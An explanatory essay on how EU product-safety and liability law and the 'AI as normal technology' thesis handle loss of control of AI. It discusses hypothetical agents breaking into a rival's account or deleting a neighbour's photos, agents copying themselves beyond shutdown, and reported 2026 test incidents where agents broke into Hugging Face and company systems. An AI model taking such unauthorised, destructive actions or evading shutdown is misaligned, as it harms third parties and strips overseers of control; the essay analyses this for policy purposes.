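# Product-safety and tool framings in AI regulation and how they cover loss of control

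## What product-safety law is and what loss of control means

Most laws on artificial intelligence treat it as something that one company makes and other people use. The maker has to show that the system is safe for a stated purpose, the user has to follow the instructions, and a public authority can take the system off the market if something goes wrong. Lawyers took this design from the rules for ordinary goods, and it is called the product-safety framing. Governments and AI companies have begun to plan for loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI model. This risk has few parallels among ordinary goods, and experts in AI governance disagree about how well product-safety rules handle it.

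Most of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 follows EU product law closely. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, and the official guidance for that chapter lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess.

### How a lift or a toy gets to market

A firm that wants to sell passenger lifts in the EU must meet the essential requirements of the 2014 Lifts Directive, which are results that every lift must achieve. For example, a lift must have devices that stop the car from falling freely or moving uncontrollably when the power or a component fails. The directive mostly leaves the method to the firm.

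The engineering detail is in technical standards. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2025) explains that three private organisations write them: CEN for most fields, CENELEC for electrical engineering and ETSI for telecommunications. Firms don't have to follow a standard. But once the European Commission, the EU's executive, has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, a product that meets the standard has a "presumption of conformity". This means authorities must assume it meets the essential requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. A firm that uses its own design instead must itself show that the product meets those requirements, which gives it a strong reason to follow the standard.

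The next step is the conformity assessment, the check before sale that the product meets the law. A toy manufacturer can usually do this alone if it has applied standards that cover all of the toy's hazards. A lift manufacturer has to use a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a national government has approved for this work. The paperwork is much the same in both cases. CMS's *2022 Blue Guide*, a law firm's note on the Commission's handbook of product law, lists the manufacturer's main tasks as preparing technical documentation, drawing up an EU declaration of conformity and putting the CE marking on the product. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the product complies, not a government approval.

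Once the lift or the toy is on sale, national authorities take over through market surveillance. They inspect goods and can order a manufacturer to fix a product, withdraw it (stop selling it) or recall it (get it back from customers). The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) reports that authorities checked nearly 1,700 online listings for childcare and gym products in a coordinated sweep. They found that 42% lacked legally required details, such as contact details for a responsible person in the EU. This finding is about missing information rather than dangerous products, but the sweep shows that officials check a sample of goods after they have gone on sale.

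CMS notes that a substantially modified product may count as a new product, and whoever modified it must then meet the same requirements as an original manufacturer.

Product-safety law depends on what a product is for and when it is placed on the market. Legislators could write a rule about falling lift cars because they knew what a lift is for and how it hurts people. The duties begin when the manufacturer places the lift on the market, meaning it first makes the lift available for distribution or use in the EU. Both the purpose and the date are harder to determine for a language model, which has no single purpose and which its developer may use in-house for months before anyone buys it.

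### From the New Approach to the New Legislative Framework

The design dates from 1985. Until then, European governments tried to write full technical specifications into each product law and had to agree on them unanimously, so a single law could take many years. In May 1985 they adopted a resolution on the New Approach, under which legislation would state only the essential requirements and the standards bodies would supply the technical specifications.

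The European Commission (2011) reported that a review of these laws found they had freed trade in goods and set robust safety requirements, but that a significant number of non-compliant products were still on the market and some notified bodies were doing unsatisfactory work. The EU responded with the New Legislative Framework of 2008. According to the Commission, the framework consists of a regulation on accreditation and market surveillance, a decision that serves as a template for future product laws, and a further market surveillance regulation added in 2019. EU laws on quite different goods share a vocabulary because of this template. According to European Parliament records, the 2008 decision established, among other things, a single definition of the CE marking and common rules on who is responsible for it.

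The framework covers a wide range of goods. ICAEW's *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), a notice from the English accountants' institute, mentions machinery, gas appliances, medical equipment, toys, pressure equipment and drones. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the Commission plans to review the framework together with the rules on standards and market surveillance, in a package it calls the European Product Act.

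### What the AI Act copies

The AI Act follows the product-safety template and has the same legal basis, the EU's power to regulate its internal market. Kaminski and Selbst describe EU product safety as the core of the Act. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, see the Act as a hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights protection, and warn that the combination can fail if nobody accounts for the structural differences between the two traditions.

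The Act sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring. Most systems pose little or no risk and are subject to few duties. The product-safety rules apply to the "high-risk" systems between these two groups, and Article 6 sets out two ways a system can qualify as high-risk.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first depends on Annex I, which lists existing product laws, including those for lifts and toys. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third-party conformity assessment. The second depends on Annex III, which lists eight areas of use, including education, employment and the administration of justice. A program that sorts job applicants' CVs is high-risk under Annex III, even though it is not physically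 dangerous.

Articles 8 to 15 do the job that the essential requirements do for lifts. The provider (the party that develops the system and supplies it) must:

- manage risks over the system's whole life;
- use suitable training data;
- keep technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
- write usable instructions for the deployer, the party that uses the system;
- design the system so that people can oversee it;
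- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The system then needs a conformity assessment, a declaration of conformity and a CE marking, as a toy does. For most uses in Annex III, the provider does the assessment itself.

The Act's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy gives an engineer very little guidance. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC is writing the standards that will define it. Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton" for this reason, with hard law on the outside and technical standards within. So the Act's protection against any given risk, including loss of control, depends a good deal on what that committee writes.

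Intended purpose matters even more here than it does for lifts. The Act defines it as the use that the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also titled Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to narrow the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that solely provides user assistance, convenience or automation has no such function. In a lift, a system that decides whether the doors may close on a passenger is a safety component. A system that predicts which floor the car should wait at is one only if its failure could endanger someone, which the definition still covers separately.

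The same amendment moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where cars and aircraft already were. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B. Each sector's own law is supposed to include equivalent requirements, and the Commission has to ensure that machinery law does so in time for August 2028.

The preamble to the amendment lists the risks that the high-risk requirements address: bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by third parties and a lack of transparency. "Unpredictable model behaviour" comes closest to loss of control, but it is broader and milder, since a model can behave unpredictably and still stop when its users tell it to.

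### The separate chapter on general-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model can perform many distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many different systems. It therefore fits badly into a scheme that starts from a product's purpose. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on these models. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that lawmakers added one later in the negotiations, with its own set of rules.

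Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties depend on what the model can do, whatever use its provider intended. No notified body examines the model before release, and it carries no CE marking.

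Independent experts drafted a voluntary *Code of Practice*, which takes the place of harmonised standards. A provider can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but the European Union stated explicitly in the Omnibus that such codes grant no presumption of conformity. A signatory therefore has less legal protection than a lift manufacturer who follows the lift standard.

The chapter is still product law, though, in what triggers it and in the sanctions it allows. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026) shows that the Act applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists requests for information, access to a model for evaluation, orders to mitigate a risk and fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw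 or recall the model, as with a faulty product.

### Products, tools, services and uses

People who debate AI law often use "product" and "tool" interchangeably. Product-safety law requires a manufacturer to prove that its product is safe before selling it. The tool framing is the claim that AI's effects trace back to the people who build and use it, as a hammer's do. The two often go together, but a regulator could demand strict safety tests of a machine without believing that everything it does traces back to a person. Gardhouse and colleagues think the tool framing no longer fits AI agents, systems that plan and act over many steps with little supervision. They find that most agents do meet the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, which expressly allows for "varying levels of autonomy". Whether an agent is also high-risk depends on what its provider intends it for.

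A service, unlike a product, is never finished. The operator of a social network changes it every week, so the law regulates its continuing operation by requiring regular risk assessments, audits and a contact point for complaints. EU law treats very large online platforms this way, and when an AI system is part of such a platform, the EU now starts its examination of the system with the platform's own risk assessments and audits. Chatbots resemble both products and services. A company releases a named model, much as a carmaker does, but then runs it on its own computers and can change it or switch it off for everyone at once.

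Use-based rules apply because of the sector or purpose in which someone uses AI. Annex III, the standard example, makes the AI Act use-based in scope, though the Act's procedures come from product law. Kaminski and Selbst wanted more attention to the possibility that an AI system which ranks job applicants is less a product than part of a bureaucratic process. They are mostly concerned with fairness and redress, and they point out that the Act gives individuals no right of redress of their own. Treating AI as part of a bureaucratic process also matters for control, because when an organisation hands its decisions to software, the people in charge can lose control of those decisions even while each piece of software works as its maker described.

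### What is in force now

The Act has come into effect in stages, and in 2026 the EU postponed the stage that matters most for product safety. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which accounts for the Omnibus.

| Date | What starts |
| --- | --- |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first bans |
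| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; transparency rules, for example for chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the regulated products of Annex I |

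The European Union delayed the high-risk duties, which were to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I. Its two main reasons were that the standards and the national authorities, both parts of the product-safety system, were late. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* shows that ministers gave final approval to the new dates on 29 June 2026, five weeks before the Annex III duties were originally due to start.

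There is also a grace period. A provider that lawfully places even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. This exemption would be sensible for lifts, but it may not last long for software that its makers revise every few months. It does give them a reason to leave an old design unchanged.

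Enforcement of the model chapter began on schedule on 2 August 2026, as the Commission confirmed in its notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Providers that placed a model on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. At the end of 2026, therefore, the high-risk rules, which most resemble the law of lifts and toys, do not yet bind providers, while the model chapter, which departs from that law and contains a definition of loss of control, is in force.

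### What "loss of control" means

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines loss of control as a risk that arises when people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible origins, including misalignment with human intent and self-replication. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that loss of control is one of four risks that a provider under the Code must always assess. At least one developer repeats the Code's definition word for word in its *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which is on the website of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

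The Code defines loss of control as people losing an ability they had. The definition does not require the model to be conscious, to want anything or to be cleverer than its operators. Because it includes the word "reliably", an off switch that works nine times in ten would not meet the standard.

Outside the Code, the term is used more loosely. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, found it in California's Senate Bill 53, a bill before the US Senate and the policies of several AI companies, but found no shared understanding of what it concretely means. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes cases ranging from very fast, where a model copies itself out of its developer's computers, to very slow, where people gradually lose power by handing over one decision after another. The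 House of Lords Library reports that experts also disagree on when, if ever, "active" loss of control, where the system itself works against human control, will become a significant risk.

A small experiment described by Gardhouse and colleagues helps distinguish three kinds of failure. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for profit. Claude sold novelty metal cubes for less than they had cost and at one point proposed to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. These were malfunctions, because the system did its assigned job badly. Employees also talked Claude into steep discounts, and when a later version ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. In these cases people exploited the system for their own ends, which resembles misuse but was harmless. A serious case of misuse would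 be a criminal directing an agent to break into a bank.

The agent could instead become a good shopkeeper, still under instructions to make a profit. It might discover that a rival vendor's account with the wholesaler has a weak password, log in and cancel the rival's deliveries, increasing its own sales. No component has failed, and the system has competently pursued something that nobody requested or authorised, so neither "malfunction" nor "misuse" describes the break-in well.

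Malfunction, misuse and unauthorised but competent action all differ from loss of control. If the owner notices the cancelled deliveries and switches the agent off, they have kept control. But a plain malfunction can destroy control if, say, the shutdown command stops working, and the essential requirement about falling lift cars deals with that sort of fault. Product law also addresses misuse, since the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse". People disagree about how well product law handles unauthorised but competent action. An agent that is good at getting results may also be good at evading the people who would stop it, and testing whether it makes a profit will not reveal that. A defender of product law can answer that a shop assistant program that breaks into other people's accounts is a defective product, however much it sells.

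## The case that product-safety rules already cover autonomous AI

People who regard the account-breaking shop assistant as a defective product can cite a good deal of legal text. The AI Act's definition of an AI system mentions autonomy, the Act's duties continue after the sale, and authorities can order a dangerous system off the market. People who hold this view can still expect agents to do serious harm; they just don't think the harm calls for a new kind of law. The European Commission seems to agree. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that when journalists asked about a proposal to slow AI development, a spokesperson replied that the EU already has "everything in place".

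### What the text of the Act offers

Article 3 of the EU AI Act covers machine-based systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy", that may show "adaptiveness after deployment" and whose outputs can "influence physical or virtual environments". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, match each phrase to something agents do. The words on autonomy cover both an agent that asks permission for every step and one that never asks. Adaptiveness covers an agent that builds up a memory or changes its plan after feedback. An agent influences its environment when it sends emails, writes files or makes payments.

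An agent's actions seem to count as outputs under the Act, although the Act's examples of outputs are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, not actions. Hacker and Holweg (2026) argue in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that the list only gives examples, and that every action an agent takes begins as text or numbers from its underlying model. This agrees with the finding of Gardhouse and colleagues that most agents meet the definition.

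The Act never uses the word "agent". Nannini and colleagues think lawmakers left it out on purpose, because a definition based on what a system does won't need rewriting each time engineers change their designs.

The duties on high-risk systems also fit agents better than the comparison with lifts suggests. The provider has to manage risks for as long as the system is in use, and under the draft standard on risk management it has to take the system's level of autonomy into account. After the sale it must monitor the system and report serious incidents. If that fails, authorities can withdraw or recall the system. In the Omnibus, the European Union (2026) confirmed that the AI Office has the same role as a national market surveillance authority for the systems it supervises. The Omnibus also lists the AI types that testing bodies must use when they apply for approval, and one entry is for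 emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". Few high-risk uses need an outside assessment, so the entry won't matter often, but EU lawmakers evidently saw agents as another kind of product that inspectors must learn to test.

The argument's main attraction is that someone is always responsible. Suppose a staffing agency uses a general AI office assistant to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, the agency takes on the provider's duties because it has changed the assistant's purpose to a high-risk one. If the assistant then rejects everyone over fifty, the authority will ask how the agency assessed the risk and what it tested. It has no reason to ask whether the assistant had goals, so regulators who disagree about whether AI agents have something like intentions would still investigate the same company and request the same documents.

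Human oversight looks like the hardest duty to reconcile with a fast, independent agent. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that providers can still meet the Act's requirement for effective oversight by building in limits and checkpoints beforehand, because people who only react to an agent's steps will often be too late. The paper presents this as one layer of protection among several.

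### How far the existing rules stretch

*AI Agents Under EU Law*, a compliance guide for companies, argues that agents amplify certain risks in ways that the existing framework "already addresses in principle", but that companies need detailed help to apply it. Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine groups and show that the same technical design can lead to very different duties. An agent that screens CVs is subject to the full high-risk rules, while one built the same way to summarise meeting notes only has to meet transparency rules.

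Their main advice is that a provider should list every external action the agent can take, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects before considering legal categories. The provider should then remove whatever the agent doesn't need. An assistant that sorts email needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. The provider should enforce these limits in the software that grants access rather than in the language model, so that the mail server will reject any request to delete a message, whatever the model generates.

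Nannini and colleagues also report a problem that their framework does not solve. An agent's behaviour can drift in use as its memory grows and it adjusts to feedback. It may eventually differ so much from the system the provider assessed that the law requires a new assessment, but nobody can tell when that happens unless the drift can be traced. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

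This conclusion supports the case for product law, but only for high-risk systems. A lift manufacturer that can't show its lift is safe may not sell it, and a defender of product law can argue that the same should go for agents. But the group's table does not treat coding agents as high-risk, even though they write and run programs, often with access to a company's servers. It assigns them transparency duties and, in some cases, the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. The prohibition therefore covers an agent that drifts while ranking CVs but not one that drifts while rewriting server software, although the coding agent is much better placed to get around its operators.

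In a footnote, the group defines "full autonomy" as a high degree of automation. The definition excludes systems that can change their own goals or field of use without oversight, which the group calls "the domain of science fiction". Its claim that the framework addresses agents in principle therefore does not extend to the worst cases of loss of control. People who cite the paper as evidence that EU law covers those cases overstate what it claims.

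### Moving oversight to the coordinating layer

Hacker and Holweg also want to keep agents within existing law, but they think regulators should look instead at orchestration, in which one program coordinates several agents. Companies typically run several narrow agents rather than one that does everything, because narrow agents are cheaper to build and test and can be reused. The coordinating program splits a job into parts and gives each part to a suitable agent. It keeps a shared memory and settles conflicts between the agents' results. It can also send work to a reviewing agent, pause for human approval before a risky step, and restart an agent stuck in a loop.

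A retailer might use one agent to forecast demand, another to order stock and a third to pay suppliers. Each could pass its own tests, but the ordering agent might still treat a speculative forecast as an approved plan, and the paying agent might then pay for the order. An inspector who examined the three agents separately would find nothing wrong, because the error came from how they interacted. All messages between the agents pass through the program that coordinates them, so the retailer can keep records, require approval for large orders and stop the whole process there.

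Hacker and Holweg classify agents as AI systems under the Act, so none of this requires a new legal category. They do propose two additions to contract law: a "traffic light" scheme, in which the authorisation an agent needs depends on the task's risk, and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent.

The proposal makes sense for a company that runs all its own agents, but it is less useful when agents from different companies deal with each other. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren distinguishes the many current products that coordinate several agents under one provider's control from interactions across organisational boundaries, which raise different problems. If a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's agent, there may be no program coordinating them both.

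Another difficulty is that the coordinator is often a language model too. If a model may pursue a task in ways nobody authorised, having another model supervise it helps only if the two don't fail in the same way. Hacker and Holweg themselves also read the Act as making a system high-risk only when its provider intends a high-risk use. A general-purpose coordinator whose provider intends no such use would escape the strictest duties, including the duty to design for human oversight.

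### A worked example: machines that learn

The best evidence that product-safety rules already cover autonomous AI comes from the rules for factory equipment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers machines that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and can operate with varying levels of autonomy. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027.

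The regulation would apply to a driverless cart that moves pallets around a warehouse and learns faster routes. The manufacturer must build the control system so that it does not cause the cart to "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". It must also be possible "at all times to correct the machinery" to keep it safe. If the cart finds a short cut through the pedestrian aisle that saves forty seconds, the manufacturer must have prevented it from adopting that route wherever doing so could be dangerous. The regulation expressly mentions changes to settings or rules that the machine itself generates while it is learning.

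As an autonomous mobile machine, the cart must also either work inside a protected zone or detect nearby people and obstacles. Where a remote supervisor is relevant, the system must alert that person to dangerous situations and let them start the cart, stop it or move it to a safe position. The cart must not run when the supervisory function is off.

The machinery rules deal with all three abilities in the code of practice's definition of loss of control:

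| Ability | Rule for the learning cart |
| --- | --- |
| Direct | Its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space |
| Modify | People can correct it at all times, and it cannot make dangerous changes to its own settings |
| Shut down | The emergency stop works in every operating mode, and nothing may block a stop command |

For a machine with a known job and a fixed workspace, the regulation does contain a loss-of-control rule, though not under that name. The rule is about results, so a cart that leaves its zone violates it whether the cause was a loose wire, a programming error or a route the cart learned by itself. No one has to decide what the cart was trying to achieve. Defenders of product law say a good rule should work this way.

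Under Article 45, a government can order the withdrawal or recall of a machine that meets every requirement but turns out to be dangerous. A company that builds a machine for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so the rules apply even if it never sells the machine. Machinery specially designed for research and temporary laboratory use is exempt.

The rules have some weaknesses. The risk assessment must include hazards from the machine's learning, but only those that are foreseeable, when the machine goes on the market, as part of its intended development. If the state of the art makes an objective impossible to reach, the manufacturer only has to get as close as it can. The regulation also doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", and Intertek (2025), a testing company, warns that the term covers far more than many engineers would assume. The definition affects cost as well as safety,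 because the European Parliament lists learning systems that perform safety functions among the few categories that always need a third-party assessment. A camera system that learns to recognise people and stops the cart would fall into that category, but a program that only picks the quickest route might not.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a note from a French occupational-risk body, explains that the Omnibus spared manufacturers a second assessment by taking machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope. EUROGIP says the change is meant to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, but its effect will depend on what the Commission writes into machinery law in their place.

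The cart may not be a good model for AI agents in general. An engineer can draw the cart's workspace on a floor plan and test the stop button by pressing it, and the regulation requires that stopping the cart cut the power to its motors. A software agent has no motors, and its nearest equivalent to a workspace is the set of accounts, networks and tools it can reach, which is why Nannini and colleagues emphasize limiting permissions. But permissions are much harder to survey than a warehouse floor, since one stolen password can open a system that nobody had listed. If an agent has copied itself to someone else's computer, cutting the power to the original does not stop the copy.

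The regulation wouldn't apply to such an agent anyway, because it defines machinery as having at least one moving part. It covers a robot that runs on a language model but not the same model answering questions in a data centre. Still, the regulation shows that product law can include a loss-of-control rule. The AI Act's high-risk chapter has no equivalent sentence about staying within a defined task.

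### Who pays when an AI goes beyond its instructions

Safety rules are meant to prevent harm, and liability rules determine who pays for it afterwards. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 law and explicitly classifies software as a product. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, a legal news notice, a recital counts developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity.

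An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect", and a court judging this must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. If the technology is so complex that the defect or the causal link is excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

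Suppose a family buys an AI agent to tidy its online storage. The family shares a storage quota with a neighbour, and the agent, without being asked, guesses the neighbour's password and deletes ten years of photographs to make room. The neighbour can claim against the manufacturer without having bought the agent, because the directive protects anyone who suffers damage and covers the destruction of private data. Few courts would find that people should expect a storage assistant to break into accounts.

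The company will probably say that it never wanted this to happen. The legal scholar Gianmarco Gori told Soares that under the directive a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. The directive's list of defences doesn't contain those words. The closest defence is for a manufacturer that can prove it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, which would help a company whose prototype was stolen and sold. That defence should fail here because the company sold the agent on purpose and failed to control only its behaviour.

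The company could argue instead that the defect appeared only later, as the agent learned. That is normally a defence, but not when the defect comes from software the manufacturer still controls, and control includes the ability to send updates. A company that runs the agent on its own servers would find it very hard to deny having control. Its best defence would be to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This would have been easier to argue before 2026, when several AI companies reported that their models had entered real systems during tests. The company might still persuade a court that no existing test would have revealed this particular behaviour. Much of the directive's value for agents will depend on how judges treat that argument.

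Now suppose the agent was an unreleased model that escaped during a test. The company never sold it, so the first defence becomes strong. The neighbour could reply that a company that develops a product for its own use is still its manufacturer, and that this company had put the model into service, which the directive defines as first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. It is debatable whether a safety test counts as such use. Gori wonders whether a provider need only say it didn't want the result, or whether someone should assess what the provider did to prevent it. The defence as written doesn't depend on precautions, so a company that left the test network open to the internet has the same defence as one that sealed it. The neighbour would have to rely on national negligence law, which the directive leaves in place.

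Businesses also can't claim compensation under the directive. Only natural persons can claim, for injury, damaged property or lost private data, and property used exclusively for work doesn't count. Soares reports that in September 2026 Google said a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Those companies could not have claimed under the new directive even if it had already applied and Google had been selling the model. A developer that loses the ability to shut a model down also owes no compensation under the directive until the model hurts someone or destroys their property or data.

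## The case that AI is a normal technology

Like defenders of product law, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, want ordinary regulation for AI, but they argue from the history of technology rather than from the statutes. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, places AI in a line of general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and the essay is probably the fullest defence of the tool framing so far. If they are right, lawmakers should worry less about what a model can do in a laboratory and more about how hospitals, banks and power companies use it.

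### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three things that people often group together as AI progress: methods, which are techniques such as large language models; applications, which are the products companies build with them; and adoption, which happens when people and organisations change how they work. Methods can improve suddenly, but applications and adoption take longer, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

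One reason for the delay is that developers can't learn quickly from mistakes when mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved in a similar way, as better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data, but this took over two decades because safety limited how fast each round could expand. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so an AI system can't learn it by reading. Organisations also have to change how they work. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people.

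High test scores don't shorten this process. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of bar exam candidates, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and the harder parts of a lawyer's job don't have set answers to grade against.

### Control outside the model

The essay divides the path to loss of control into two steps. More capable AI systems may gain more power, and powerful systems may then act against people's interests. Researchers who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, tend to doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, the attempt to make models act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

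Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that alignment can be the main defence against harm, because whether an act is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A model asked for a persuasive email doesn't have the information to distinguish a sender who is selling shoes from one who is stealing passwords. *At a glance*, an index of their writing, lists a March 2024 piece called "AI safety is not a model property", so the idea predates the essay. They therefore think the main defences should be "downstream" of the model, in email filters, browsers and account security. In the earlier example, the shopkeeping agent breaks into a rival's account with the wholesaler. If the wholesaler required a second login step, a weak password would no longer be enough to let in the agent or a human thief.

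"AI as Normal Technology" treats control as much broader than alignment. At one extreme, a company trusts the model to make its own safety decisions. At the other, a person has to approve every action and usually ends up approving them all without reading them. Most of the useful methods are in between. A company can audit a system, monitor it and call in a person when it behaves oddly, install circuit breakers that halt it at a set threshold, limit its access to what its task needs, and make its actions reversible. Many of these methods come from cybersecurity and the engineering of complex systems. The paper predicts that a growing share of human work will consist of this kind of supervision.

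"AI as Normal Technology" recommends making society resilient, so that it can absorb a shock and limit the damage. It proposes incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early warning systems and better AI tools for defenders. It opposes what it calls nonproliferation, including export controls, licences to build powerful models and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It argues that enforcement would have to become steadily harsher because the know-how is already widespread and training costs are falling. It also argues that nonproliferation would leave many products dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses, like the shared flaws that let worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The paper acknowledges that open models could make a superintelligence harder to contain, if one appeared, and recommends promoting open models cautiously.

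"AI as Normal Technology" objects to policies premised on catastrophic misalignment partly on political grounds. It argues that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that these policies do so. It calls such misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero but research could help to find out. It compares this risk to that of an asteroid that in early 2025 had an estimated 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question.

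### What the thesis does not claim

The title has misled many readers, so *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) compared AI to the industrial revolution and said "We're not AI skeptics." In an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), he predicted that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely enough.

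*AI as Normal Technology* describes the picture of AI as a humanlike intelligence as inaccurate and unhelpful, but its argument is about power and access and doesn't depend on AI lacking a mind. Limiting a system's access works the same way whether or not the system is conscious. Some critics also set the question of consciousness aside. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours legal rights for machine minds but argues that broad automation would be highly abnormal whatever one thinks about consciousness.

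The essay excludes military AI. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, the essay's argument also does not extend to laws on harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

### From the thesis to policy

Narayanan and Kapoor say they are stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition. Still, their policy advice depends on something like this argument:

1. AI does harm mainly when organisations deploy it, and much less while companies develop and test it.
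2. Organisations adopt AI for consequential work slowly enough for regulators to respond.
3. An AI system has to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones, so dangerous behaviour shows up early.
4. People can control AI with measures outside the model, even when alignment fails.
5. Limits on who may have powerful models would be unenforceable and would leave society more fragile.
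6. Governments should therefore regulate the use of AI, sector by sector, and invest in resilience. They should leave model development largely alone, apart from transparency rules.

The incidents of summer 2026 are strong evidence against the premise that harm comes mainly from deployment. During an evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. The premise may still be true of job losses, discrimination and most other harms, but it is unreliable for loss of control because the most prominent cases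 so far happened in tests.

The claim that adoption is slow has better support. However, about 40% of American adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years. *AI as Normal Technology* replies that this comparison ignores how much people use AI and how expensive a PC was. Business figures from late 2026 mostly support the paper's view. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau survey data showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a conference of historians that people were taking up the technology "in the most normal way imaginable".

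Software is an exception. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, according to the same Census figures. Agents have also improved fast, so the essay's remarks about their unreliability are now dated. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

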